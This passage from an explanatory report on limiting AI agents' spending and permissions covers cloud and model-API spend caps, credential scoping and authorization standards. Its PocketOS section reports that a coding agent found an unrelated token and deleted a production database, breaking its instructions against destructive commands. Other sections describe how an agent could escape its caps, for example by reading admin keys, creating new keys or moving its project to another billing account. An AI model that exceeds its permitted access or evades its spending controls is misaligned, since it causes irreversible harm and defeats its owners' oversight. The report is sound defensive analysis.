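Google began a private preview of spend caps in April 2026 and a public preview on 28 July, then made the caps generally available in November. The private preview was also meant to cover Google's Maps services, but the public preview left them out.

Each Google Cloud spend cap applies to one service in one project for one calendar month. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, the Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Aleinikov (2026) counts six in *Google Cloud Budget Spend Caps*, but Google's own list is safer to rely on. Aleinikov also says the caps do not cover some costs, including those of Kubernetes clusters (groups of servers that run a customer's programs).

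Google offers no single spend cap that covers several projects. A company with 50 projects and a $500 monthly Gemini cap on each could therefore spend up to $25,000 a month on Gemini alone, before any overshoot. The November release let customers manage caps through an API, which makes it practical to set that many. New projects still start without a cap, so an agent that can create one can spend there uncapped.

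#### How quickly a cap acts

For some services, Google compares the cap with estimated costs at list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, because it can produce these estimates faster than a bill. A customer with a 30% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose access after spending about $700, and a customer using free credits could hit the cap without owing anything.

In return, the cap acts much sooner than the billing system could. For AI services, it takes effect within minutes of spending reaching the threshold, according to Google's announcement of the public preview, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). Where Google has no fast estimate, the cap waits for actual cost data, which usually arrives within a day but can take longer. Google doesn't specify which of the four services this affects. Nambi promises enforcement within minutes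 only for AI services, so a Cloud Run cap may not act as fast.

Once the cap takes effect, Google blocks new requests but lets those already in progress finish and bills the customer for them. Servers and storage that exist independently of the requests also keep incurring charges. The cap blocks even usage that the customer has committed to pay for in return for a discount, and the customer still owes the fees for that commitment.

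Google suggests setting the budget slightly below the most the customer can afford, because the customer also pays for any spending over the budget. A margin that small wouldn't cover spending as fast as the thief's on the stolen Gemini key.

#### How a cap comes off

In the July preview, a block stayed in place until somebody lifted it. Since November, Google has automatically lifted blocks and reset the total to zero at the start of each month. This suits a business that wants its application running again, but it also lets an agent that is still retrying resume spending. With a $500 cap, an agent can spend $1,000 in two days by using up one month's budget on the 30th and the next month's on the 1st.

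A customer who can't wait can lift the cap by hand, but it then won't trigger again that month unless the customer raises its amount. Suppose a stuck agent uses up a $500 cap on the 10th, and an employee lifts it so a colleague can finish some work. If nobody raises the cap, the agent has no spend cap on that service for the remaining three weeks. Google doesn't let customers edit a cap during a block, so they must lift it before raising the amount, which leaves the service uncapped between the two steps.

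Moving the project to another billing account has a similar effect. Google deletes the project's spend caps, and if one of them was blocking a service, the service starts working again and new charges can accrue. A company could easily remove its caps by accident this way while reorganising its accounts. It has to recreate them under the new billing account.

After the delay, Google's caps pass the refusal test for the services they cover. To keep an agent from changing its own cap, the customer can withhold the permission to configure spend caps. That permission exists at the project level as well as the billing account level, so an agent with broad rights over its project may hold it without access to the company's main billing settings. A careful customer would also withhold the permission to move the project to another billing account.

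Google's caps are weakest on coverage because they don't apply to ordinary rented servers, though they would have sharply reduced the $82,314 theft. AWS's design stops much more of a project, but can do far more damage in the process.

### Azure's spending limit

Azure has had a hard spending limit for years, but only for customers who are spending credit. The limit is on by default for new customers with a free account or a subscription that includes credit over several months. It equals the amount of credit, so a free account with $200 of credit has a $200 limit. Customers can remove the limit but can't change its size.

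When a customer reaches the spending limit, Azure disables their services for the rest of the billing period. It stops the virtual machines and makes stored data read-only, and the customer loses some settings, such as virtual IP addresses. If the subscription gets new credit each month, Azure re-enables it when the next period begins, but the customer has to redeploy the resources.

Customers on pay-as-you-go or commitment plans can't turn on Azure's spending limit, according to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit* (2024). When a customer asked on Microsoft's forum how to cap a pay-as-you-go account (Lily, 2023, *How can I put a spending limit*), David Pazdera replied that such subscriptions don't support spending limits. CIAOPS was still recommending email alerts in July 2026, which suggests that Microsoft had not added a general limit by then.

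This arrangement leaves the customers with the most to lose unprotected. Customers with $200 of free credit get a hard limit by default but lose it when they upgrade to pay-as-you-go, just as an agent's mistakes start to cost them money.

Azure's spending limit passes the refusal test where it applies. Only the account administrator can remove it, and only if the subscription has a valid payment method, so an agent without that role can't easily do so. However, support plans, some Microsoft licences and most third-party services in the Azure Marketplace can incur separate charges despite the limit. An agent that can buy from the Marketplace could incur these charges on an account that its owner thinks is capped.

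Microsoft now offers separate controls for AI spending in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. They can track the money or tokens used by a project, a model, an agent or a single hosted agent session. According to Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (18 November 2026), Foundry counts usage as requests run and can alert the customer or block new requests at a chosen threshold.

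When several agents share an account, a limit on each agent or session is more useful than one on the whole account, because the platform can stop an agent that gets stuck while the others carry on. Foundry's control passes the refusal test when the customer chooses blocking over alerts, but it was still a preview in November. It covers only Foundry's own projects, models and agents, so it doesn't limit what an agent spends if it uses Azure credentials to rent servers outside Foundry.

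### How the caps compare

The table is current as of early December 2026, except for the Azure column, which relies on Microsoft's 2024 text. It leaves out Bedrock Gateway and the Foundry cost controls, which are both in preview.

| | AWS spend limit | AWS AI budget with blocking | Google Cloud spend cap | Azure spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project, for up to ten projects | Bedrock use in one account | One of four services in one project | A subscription that includes credit |
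| Delay | No published figure | Minutes | Minutes for AI services, possibly a day or more for others | No published figure |
| What keeps billing | Snapshots and database storage after an early pause; nothing beyond the limit, by AWS's description | Reserved capacity, Guardrails and every service except Bedrock | Requests in progress, servers, storage, commitments and uncapped services | Support plans, some licences and most third-party Marketplace services |
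| Who may lift it | The project owner | Whoever controls the management account | Anyone with permission to configure spend caps | The account administrator |
| Default | Off | Off | Off | On |

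## Spending caps at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Gemini API

An agent that never rents a server still incurs charges for the model it uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API, an interface that other programs call, and charge mainly by the token. Capping this spending should be easier than capping a cloud account, because the company can price each call as soon as it ends, and most charges stop when the customer stops making calls. All three companies now offer hard limits, but OpenAI withdrew its first ones and took about a year to restore them.

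### How OpenAI dropped its hard limits and restored them

In May 2024 OpenAI let customers divide their account into projects with separate keys and monthly spending caps. Willison noted in *OpenAI* on 15 May that, according to the settings page, "subsequent API requests will be rejected" once a project passed its cap. He had long wanted this so that he could publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it went viral.

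During 2025 OpenAI turned its spending caps into alerts. Customers say it gave no notice, so the date comes from their complaints. In the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, one customer reported that the organisation-wide cap had become an alert, and another replied that projects could still have a limit. Later, in *Project limits not being respected*, a customer with dozens of projects reported setting a $1 budget on a test project and spending past it. OpenAI sent a warning email but kept answering requests. According to the customer, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that project limits now only triggered notifications and that the documentation was wrong. The customer could also edit the limit from an account that supposedly lacked permission.

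OpenAI changed its settings text to describe budgets as "soft spending thresholds" that did not interrupt requests. A customer quoted the text in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* and pointed out that OpenAI still cut organisations off at its own monthly maximum, so it clearly had the technology to enforce a limit. In October 2025 a Hacker News user, ea016, warned in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API, you can only get warnings* that a leaked key could now cost a customer on the highest tier up to $200,000 a month.

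Some customers believed that the caps still worked. When the budget buttons vanished in spring 2026, one customer wrote in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that project caps had been stopping requests until five days earlier, usually a few minutes late. The same customer had just seen spending on one project reach $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap. Another replied that no hard cap had worked for about a year. The trade site PPC Land (2026) wrote in March that OpenAI's caps halted access. OpenAI may have kept enforcing old caps for some accounts, or the first customer's projects may have stopped for another reason, such as an empty credit balance.

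OpenAI restored hard spending limits for organisations and projects on 22 July, according to its *Changelog* (2026). From 26 May, administrators had been able to manage spend alerts through the API, but not to set hard limits there.

### What OpenAI enforces now

As of December 2026, an OpenAI customer who wants a hard cap has to set a monthly limit and then turn on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit". If the switch is off, OpenAI monitors spending but keeps answering requests. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that an organisation's limit covers all its projects, while a project's limit covers only the requests billed to that project. When one project reaches its limit, the others can continue. The stopped project starts working again when someone raises or removes its limit, or when the next month begins.

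OpenAI has also begun to support limits on individual API keys. *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, updated in early December, lists an error for a key that has reached its own monthly hard limit. The main guide covers only organisations and projects, so key limits are probably very new. They suit agents well because a customer can give each agent its own key and cap, so one that gets stuck won't use up the others' budgets.

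OpenAI rejects requests over any of these limits with error 429, which it also uses for rate limits. Programs usually respond to a 429 by waiting and retrying, which works for a rate limit but not for a spend cap. An agent that checks only the number could retry until the end of the month and then start spending again. A better agent would read the accompanying code, such as project_spend_limit_exceeded, and stop.

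OpenAI says enforcement is "not instantaneous" and spending can slightly exceed the limit, but it doesn't say how many minutes the delay can last. A customer replying to its August announcement, *Track usage and spend by API key*, put the overshoot at 10–20% of the cap without explaining how they had measured it. The overshoot is unlikely to be a fixed percentage in general, since it doesn't depend on the size of the cap. On OpenAI's highest tier, an organisation can send 40 million tokens a minute to GPT-6 Sol, which costs $2 per million input tokens. At that rate, input alone costs $80 a minute, so a five-minute delay would cost $400.

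### Anthropic's limits and workspaces

Anthropic groups customers into usage tiers, each with a monthly spending cap, and lets customers set a lower limit for themselves. They can also divide their organisation into workspaces, each with its own spend and rate limits. A workspace without its own spend limit can spend up to the organisation's limit.

An organisation that reaches its tier cap loses access until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless Anthropic grants it a higher limit sooner. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a request over the tier cap gets a 429 error, but one over a limit the customer set usually gets a 400, the standard code for an invalid request. Software normally treats a 400 as final, so an agent that ignores the details of errors is more likely to stop than after a 429. When the workspace for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes over its customer-set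 limit, Anthropic may instead send a 429 with the number of seconds to wait before retrying.

Every organisation has a default workspace, but a spend limit on it may not count or stop usage from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents. It can also miss usage from Anthropic's website for developers, and from Claude Code when a member signs in with an account on that website and uses the default workspace. The organisation's limit covers all of this usage, so if a customer caps only the default workspace, a hosted agent could still spend up to the organisation's limit.

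Rate limits restrict how much an agent can spend beyond a cap before Anthropic enforces it, but caching can increase that amount. When an agent repeatedly sends the same long instructions, Anthropic can store them and charge less for reading them again. These cached tokens usually don't count towards the input token limit. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80% of the input coming from the cache, an agent can send 10 million input tokens a minute, and the customer pays for all of them.

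Anthropic also restricts how fast usage can grow. Its *ramp limit* allows an organisation to exceed its highest recent usage of a model by one fixed step each minute, until it reaches the ordinary rate limit. An agent that keeps doubling its sub-agents can therefore increase its token use by only that step each minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* is looser, advising customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an agent on the highest tier could go from one million tokens a minute to 40 million in about two and a half hours.

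### The Gemini API's project and account caps

Google added monthly spending caps for projects to AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, on 16 March 2026. They are separate from the Google Cloud budgets that can also cap the Gemini API. Stephen and Babar (2026) warned in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the caps had a delay of about ten minutes and that customers would pay for anything they spent in the meantime.

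A billing error in August 2025 showed why customers wanted caps. Google charged some developers for images they had never generated, and one reported more than $70,000 in charges. Another deleted every API key and still saw the bill grow by $200 in 20 minutes. Google acknowledged the error and promised refunds. PPC Land argued that a $100 cap would have stopped the charges from escalating. That is probably true for new requests, but a cap can't stop charges the billing system is already processing.

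Long-running tasks, such as batch jobs and agent sessions, are also an exception to the ten-minute figure. According to Google's *Billing*, they may go past a project's cap, and Google doesn't say by how much.

Google sets a second cap, based on the customer's tier, on total Gemini spending across all projects on a billing account. When spending reaches the cap, Google pauses the service for every project on the account until the first of the next month. A runaway agent in a test project could therefore take the company's main product offline, so a low cap on the test project protects the product as well as the budget. Neither cap is available to customers who pay by invoice, who probably include many of the largest.

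### Automatic promotion to a higher tier

The caps that companies assign to customers rise as customers spend more. The amounts below are current as of early December 2026. OpenAI reduced its paid tiers from five to three in October.

| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Monthly cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a supported country | $100 |
| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 |
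| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 of credit in total | $5,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 of credit in total | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Usage history and account standing | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and account standing | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Custom | Arrange limits with Anthropic | None |
| Gemini Tier 1 | Link an active billing account | $250 |
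| Gemini Tier 2 | Pay $100 and wait 3 days after the first payment | $2,000 |
| Gemini Tier 3 | Pay $1,000 and wait 30 days after the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

OpenAI's lower paid caps give a prepaid customer almost no protection. To spend $500 in a month on the Build tier, the customer would first have to buy about $500 of credit. But OpenAI promotes the organisation to Launch once its purchases reach $100, and to Grow once they reach $500. Unless free credits cover some of the usage or the promotion comes late, the first of these caps that a prepaid customer can reach is the $200,000 one. The main limit on the bill is then the credit balance.

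Google's waiting periods make its caps more useful against a runaway agent on a new account. The agent can't move the account past Tier 1 in its first two days, however much it spends, so Google should stop it at about $250. This protection weakens as the account ages, because past spending on any Google Cloud product counts towards promotion to a higher tier. A company that has paid a modest cloud bill for years may already be on Tier 3 when it makes its first Gemini call. The company that lost $82,314 to a stolen Gemini key had a usual bill of $180 a month, which would have qualified it for Tier 3 after about six months.

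Tier caps mainly limit the provider's risk from fraud and customers who can't pay. Customers who want a fixed cap have to set their own. Google's project caps, for example, don't change when the account moves up a tier.

### Auto-reload of prepaid credit

Prepaid credit can work as a hard limit by itself. Google has required some new Gemini customers to prepay since March 2026 and is moving existing accounts to prepayment too. Customers can start with as little as $5. When the balance reaches zero, every key in every project on the billing account stops working, and Google returns error 402 (payment required).

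Auto-reload removes that limit by charging the customer's card whenever the balance runs low. In Google's example, it adds $100 each time the balance falls below $30. An agent that spends $1,000 overnight would trigger about ten of these charges. Google recommends auto-reload to avoid interruptions, which is sensible for a live application but defeats the purpose of a small prepaid balance for an experimental agent.

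Google lets customers keep auto-reload and still have a ceiling by limiting the monthly total of automatic charges. With $50 in the account and a $200 limit on automatic charges, an agent can spend at most $250, plus any overshoot. Manual purchases don't count towards the limit, so an agent that can reach the billing page could buy more credit. In spring 2026, when OpenAI's caps were missing, one customer concluded that OpenAI's similar monthly limit on automatic recharges was the only ceiling left.

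Spending can far exceed a prepaid balance. In April 2026 a software engineer reported in *$563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026) that an agent built with OpenClaw had used up a $5 OpenAI balance and continued to run. According to the engineer, OpenAI billed more than 23 million tokens after the balance ran out, even though its servers were returning 429 errors at the time. This could happen if the empty balance registered on some of OpenAI's servers before others. In a reply quoted in the post, OpenAI support wrote that prepaid credits "do not always function as an immediate hard stop". This is one customer's account, from before OpenAI restored hard limits. Google also warns that Gemini balances can go negative, and it deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase.

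### Limits that a key can raise or delete

In early May 2026 an OpenAI customer complained in *API Endpoint To Manage Project Budgets* (2026) that people had to change project budgets by hand on the website. OpenAI now lets software do this through its Admin API, a set of calls for managing an account, which is useful for a company with hundreds of projects. But a program that can set a limit can usually remove it too. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents one call that deletes the organisation's hard limit and another that replaces it with any amount. Both require an admin key, which is separate from the keys that programs use to call models.

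Anthropic has a similar call, and a new limit overwrites the old one. Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* describes the version for organisations and workspaces as an early preview, open only to customers who request access. Those limits must have an amount. On the Claude Enterprise plan, the call sets limits on individual users, and an empty value means the user has no limit for that period.

A Gemini key has no billing settings of its own, but anyone with the editor role on a project can change the project's spending cap in AI Studio. The role is broad, and a coding agent might well need it for other work. Moving a project to another billing account also resets its recorded spending to zero while keeping the cap. An agent with a $100 cap and permission to move its project could spend $100, move the project and spend another $100.

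### Separating the agent's key from its limit

To pass the self-change test, the customer has to keep the credential that spends money separate from the one that controls the limit. At OpenAI, this means giving the agent a key in its own project and storing the admin key where the agent can't read it. If both keys are in the same settings file, the agent can read the admin key and use it to change its own limit.

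An agent's role in a project also affects whether it can get around a spending limit. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* explains that a project's owners can set its spend limit but ordinary members can't. Members can create new keys, so an agent with a member's full access might escape a limit on one key by making another. A project limit would still apply to the new key's spending, and since September 2026 administrators have been able to turn off key creation. A key for a service account, the kind meant for software, can by default read and change everything in its project, so its permissions are worth checking.

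Setting limits at two levels protects the customer if one credential leaks. Suppose a project has a $200 limit inside an organisation with a $500 limit. An agent that gains the project owner's access can remove the project's limit, but only someone with control of the organisation can change the organisation's limit. The same arrangement works at Anthropic with a separate workspace inside a capped organisation.

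An agent that operates a web browser should have its own browser profile that isn't signed in to any account that controls billing. If the browser is signed in as the organisation's owner, the agent can raise the limit on the settings page without an admin key.

### Charges from other companies

Each company's cap applies only to its own charges. An agent with keys from all three and a $500 cap at each can spend $1,500 a month on models before any overshoot. If it also has an AWS key, none of the three caps limits what it spends on servers, so the DN42 operator could have capped model spending at $20 and still received a $6,531 bill from AWS.

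A developer's spending cap may not cover its models when a customer buys them through another service. OpenAI's models have been available through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026, and a customer who uses them there needs a limit at AWS. Google's Agent Platform also sells Gemini models, but it bills for them through the customer's ordinary cloud account, separately from the Gemini API's prepaid credit. An agent with access to both can keep using Gemini through the Agent Platform after the prepaid balance reaches zero.

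## Permissions: what an agent's credentials allow

A platform checks an agent's permissions before it does any billable work, so permissions can stop an agent without the delay that weakens spending caps. They can also stop harmful actions that cost nothing, such as deleting a database. How much permissions help depends on how precisely the platform lets a customer specify what the agent may do.

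### How a platform decides

The simplest credential is a bearer key, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. The platform looks up which account the key belongs to and carries out the request. Many bearer keys allow everything their creator is allowed to do.

OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, lets people give an application limited access to their accounts. The application requests named permissions, called scopes, such as permission to read a calendar. If the person agrees, the service issues a token limited to those scopes and checks each request against them. Anyone who steals the token can usually use it, but only for what the person approved.

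Large cloud providers rely on roles and policies. A policy is a list of rules that allow or deny particular actions on particular resources. A role is an identity with policies attached, which a person or program can take on for a limited time. Following the process that AWS (2025) describes, a request from an agent with a role goes roughly like this:

1. If any policy that applies to the request explicitly denies the action, AWS refuses it, whatever the other policies allow.
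2. If the account belongs to an organisation whose account-wide policies don't allow the action, AWS refuses it.
3. If no policy gives the agent permission for the action, AWS refuses it.
4. Otherwise, AWS carries out the request.

A new role starts with no permissions, so an agent gets only those that someone has chosen to allow. But people often choose a ready-made "full access" policy.

The account-wide rules in the second step include service control policies (SCPs). According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an SCP limits what anyone in an account can do but grants no permissions itself. The limit applies even to the root user, who otherwise has full access. An agent with administrator rights in the account can't lift the SCP, so SCPs do well on the self-change test.

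SCPs don't apply to the management account, which runs the organisation. If a small customer with a single AWS account uses it to create an organisation, that account becomes the management account, and an SCP won't restrict an agent working there. The customer has to open a second account for the agent.

### A policy that allows only small servers

This SCP, adapted from AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)*, blocks the launch of any server except a t2.micro, one of AWS's smallest types:

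```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlySmallServers",
    "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": { "ec2:InstanceType": "t2.micro" }
    },
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*"
  }]
}
```

The rule denies RunInstances, the call that launches servers, for any server type other than t2.micro. An SCP can only remove permissions, so the agent also needs an ordinary policy that allows it to launch servers.

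A t2.micro server has one virtual processor and costs $0.0116 an hour, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 T2 Instances*. Running the processor hard for a long time can add as much as 5 cents an hour, so each server costs at most $0.0616 an hour, or $1.48 a day.

The policy doesn't limit how many servers the agent can start, so the most it can spend in a day depends on the quota. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* gives a default quota of five virtual processors per region (a geographic group of data centres) for standard servers. With that quota, the agent could run five t2.micros in a region for at most $7.39 a day. If it could use 20 regions at the same price, the maximum would be about $148 a day.

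These figures can rise, because AWS automatically increases the quota as the customer's usage grows. An agent that keeps its servers busy might therefore raise its own quota without asking anyone. With a quota of 256 processors, the agent could spend $378 a day in a single region.

The calculation covers only the servers, not their disks, their network traffic or any other AWS service. It also assumes that the agent can't enlarge a server after launching it, but this SCP doesn't block the separate AWS call that changes a stopped server's type. AWS acknowledges a similar gap for disks, where an SCP can require a certain type at creation but can't stop someone from converting the disk to another type later. Allowing only the few calls an agent needs is safer than trying to list every call it shouldn't make.

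### What a scope leaves out

An OAuth scope typically specifies a kind of action, such as making payments, but not the amount, frequency, recipient or purpose. In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*. The standard partly addresses this problem by letting an application send such details in a structured form. It gives the example of a request to "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A", which ordinary scopes can't express.

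This helps limit the amount and the target if the service can interpret those details and enforces them. Limiting the number of payments is harder because the service has to keep a count of those it has already made. Limiting the purpose is harder still, because a credential that lets an agent delete old files during a clean-up also lets it delete the wrong ones, and the two requests can look identical to the platform.

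A key can also gain permissions after a customer creates it. Google had long told developers that its API keys weren't secrets and could go in the code of public web pages. Some of those keys later began to work for Gemini. Truffle Security found nearly 3,000 exposed keys that now gave access to Gemini, according to the newsletter Last Week in AWS.

Some platforms are making narrow keys easier to choose. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) describes a July update that added ready-made sets of permissions to the model-sharing site, including one for read-only access and one for running models. This should help, because people in a hurry usually take the easiest option. But a preset for running models still doesn't limit how many times an agent can run them.

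### The $14,000 Bedrock bill

The three-person agency that lost $14,000 in a day usually paid $10 to $15 a month. It had been trying out a chatbot on Bedrock that used Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the expected bill was under $100, according to Schmidt's account as InfoQ reported it.

The team had reused existing access keys, which gave full access to Bedrock. In 2025 AWS had also removed the setting customers used to switch on individual models, so all models were available by default. The thieves could therefore run models the chatbot didn't need.

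Limiting the keys to Haiku would have blocked the expensive models, but the thieves could still have called Haiku, so InfoQ's conclusion that existing controls would have blocked their requests is too strong. If the thieves were using a model that cost five times as much as Haiku, the same calls on Haiku would have cost $2,800, at least 28 times what the team expected to pay. Thieves who wanted to resell access to the best models might have given up, but the permissions wouldn't have forced them to.

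InfoQ also recommends replacing permanent keys with roles, which issue temporary credentials. The thieves would then have lost access when the copied credentials expired, unless they could still get into the server and collect new ones.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

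The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but the instructions didn't stop it. A rate limit wouldn't have stopped it either, because the deletion took only one request.

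In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API had carried out the deletion immediately. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", with no way to narrow its permissions. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer narrower tokens but that its website hadn't made the choice obvious, and PocketOS had ended up with one that covered its whole account.

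Railway's *Public API* lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single environment within a project, so customers can restrict where a token works. They can't restrict these tokens to one kind of action, such as managing domains. Railway's OAuth tokens do have permissions for specific kinds of action, but according to a reply in a forum thread started by brezzy1337, personal tokens bypass the permission check.

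A token limited to staging would have saved PocketOS's database. But the domains probably belonged to the live site, in which case even the narrowest suitable token would have covered production and could probably have deleted the volume too. The Railway customer 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens can create and delete volumes but can't rename them. Anyone whose software needs to rename a volume has to use a more powerful token, so one missing permission can lead customers to grant many others that their software doesn't need.

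PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup because the newer ones seemed to have been deleted with the volume. Its customers spent that Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, and told Crane by 27 April.

Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would now take 48 hours to become final, as they already did on its website. An agent can still request a deletion, but people have time to reverse it. For destructive actions, this delay may be more useful than finer-grained permissions, because it still helps when the agent has a good reason to hold the permission.

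Abdelwahab also recommended Railway's connector for AI tools, which uses short-lived tokens and limits an agent to a fixed set of operations on the projects that the customer selects. He wrote that an agent using it can't "go rogue". That is true at most for an agent with no other means of access, and the PocketOS agent found another by searching the files it could read.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

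An agent that starts sub-agents has to give them some authority. The easiest way is to share its own key, but then a sub-agent that only needs to read a file can do everything its parent can.

AWS offers a safer method. A program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach a session policy, which narrows what those credentials allow. If the role can read and delete files but the session policy allows only reading, a sub-agent with the new credentials can normally only read. However, if the owner of a resource grants access directly to a particular session, the session keeps that access unless the session policy explicitly denies it.

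Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let an agent narrow a credential without contacting the platform. The service first creates a token with an identifier and a signature. It computes the signature from the identifier and a secret key, *k*, that only the service knows. Anyone holding the token can then add a restriction, called a caveat, and compute a new signature from the old one:

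*s*₀ = H(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = H(*s*₀, "project A only")

*s*₂ = H(*s*₁, "read only")

H is a keyed hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The parent agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the two caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁. When the sub-agent makes a request, the service repeats the calculation from *k*. It accepts the request only if the result matches *s*₂ and the request obeys both caveats.

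The sub-agent can add a third caveat before passing the token on. It can't remove "read only", because that would require *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. Each holder can therefore reduce the token's authority but not increase it. Biscuits, a later design, do much the same with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without holding the secret that created it.

The guarantee covers only the token itself. If the sub-agent runs on the same machine and can read the parent's original token, it can use that one instead.

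Narrowing a token also doesn't limit total spending unless the service tracks that total. Suppose a parent agent gives ten sub-agents a token with the caveat "no purchase over $20". Each sub-agent can still make any number of $20 purchases. To limit the ten to $100 combined, the service would have to deduct every purchase from one shared balance.

### Standards work in 2026

Much of the IETF's work on agent authorization aims to extend existing standards to agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed best practices based on OAuth and on WIMSE, an IETF project for identifying programs that run across several systems. Employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta helped write the draft. The WIMSE working group had adopted it by September and replaced it with a draft of its own. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the document, which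 is still some way from a finished standard.

According to minutes from the IETF (2026), one proposal at a WIMSE meeting on 3 June was to avoid static credentials shared in advance and use OAuth for delegated authority. The minutes also describe the relevant OAuth specifications as a "maze". Two days earlier, a participant in the OAuth group had counted 32 agent-related drafts in six months, seven of them on delegation, and the minutes of that IETF meeting record the complaint that there was "too much for one person to read".

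Several proposals address agents that pass their authority on. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines existing OAuth extensions to cover evidence of a user's consent and delegation through several steps. A proposed new charter for the IETF's OAuth group (*WG Review*) would include agents that act for users across different organisations' systems. This case is hard because no single platform can observe the whole chain.

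The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. Its October 2025 white paper on agent identity concluded that existing standards work reasonably well for simple agents within one organisation but fall short for agents that operate across organisations or delegate to others.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also at an early stage. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in NIST's series on agent identity and authorization. Neither blog post is binding. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, but they cover tokens in general.

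Even with a finished standard, platforms would still decide most of what an agent's credentials allow. The standard could give a hosting company a common format for a permission like "may manage domains but not delete volumes", but the company would still have to build that distinction into its own API.

### Whether narrow permissions make spend caps unnecessary

A policy that restricts an agent to small servers doesn't limit how many it can start. Schmidt argues that such a restriction limits the damage an agent can do, and in the t2.micro example the cost was only $7.39 a day, which few people would bother to cap. But the cost stayed that low because a quota limited the number of servers. Without the quota, the agent could have started 1,000 t2.micros and spent $1,478 a day.

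The same reasoning applies to anything an agent can buy. If it can take several kinds of action, and action *i* costs at most *pᵢ* dollars and can happen at most *nᵢ* times a day, then:

highest daily spending = *p*₁*n*₁ + *p*₂*n*₂ + …

Narrow permissions rule out some actions and can lower the price of others, but they usually don't limit how many times an agent repeats an action. If even one permitted action costs money and the agent can repeat it without limit, total spending has no maximum.

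This matters most for calls to AI models, because an agent can't work without them. *Tokenomics at scale*, an account of the software company Jamf's use of Bedrock, notes that one engineer running a coding agent on an expensive model can use more tokens in a few hours than a team does in a week. Jamf had given its engineers broad access to Bedrock, so every call would have passed a permission check.

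People who know AWS well also want caps. The cloud-billing consultant Corey Quinn told Speed that he buys most of his Claude usage directly from Anthropic, partly because it offers cutoffs and limits on each key. He said these controls had saved him from some expensive mistakes.

Schmidt's argument is stronger if narrow permissions are combined with quotas and rate limits on whatever the agent is still allowed to do. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, treats permissions, rate limits and token budgets as separate controls and recommends checking them in that order. If an agent is limited to five small servers and rate-limited access to one cheap model, its owner can calculate the maximum cost in advance and may reasonably decide not to add a spend cap.

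The most an agent could spend gets harder to work out as its list of permitted actions grows. A maximum of $7.39 a day in each of 20 regions comes to more than $4,400 a month. A spend cap limits the total across every service it covers, including services the owner forgot the agent could use.

Keeping permissions narrow also takes work. AWS records when an account's users and roles last tried to use each service, so owners can remove permissions for services that go unused. This suits an agent that does the same job every day. If an agent's tasks change from week to week, it may soon need a permission it didn't use last month. Its owner will probably leave its access broad, and so has more reason to set a spend cap.

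## Payment limits: cards, signed mandates and digital wallets

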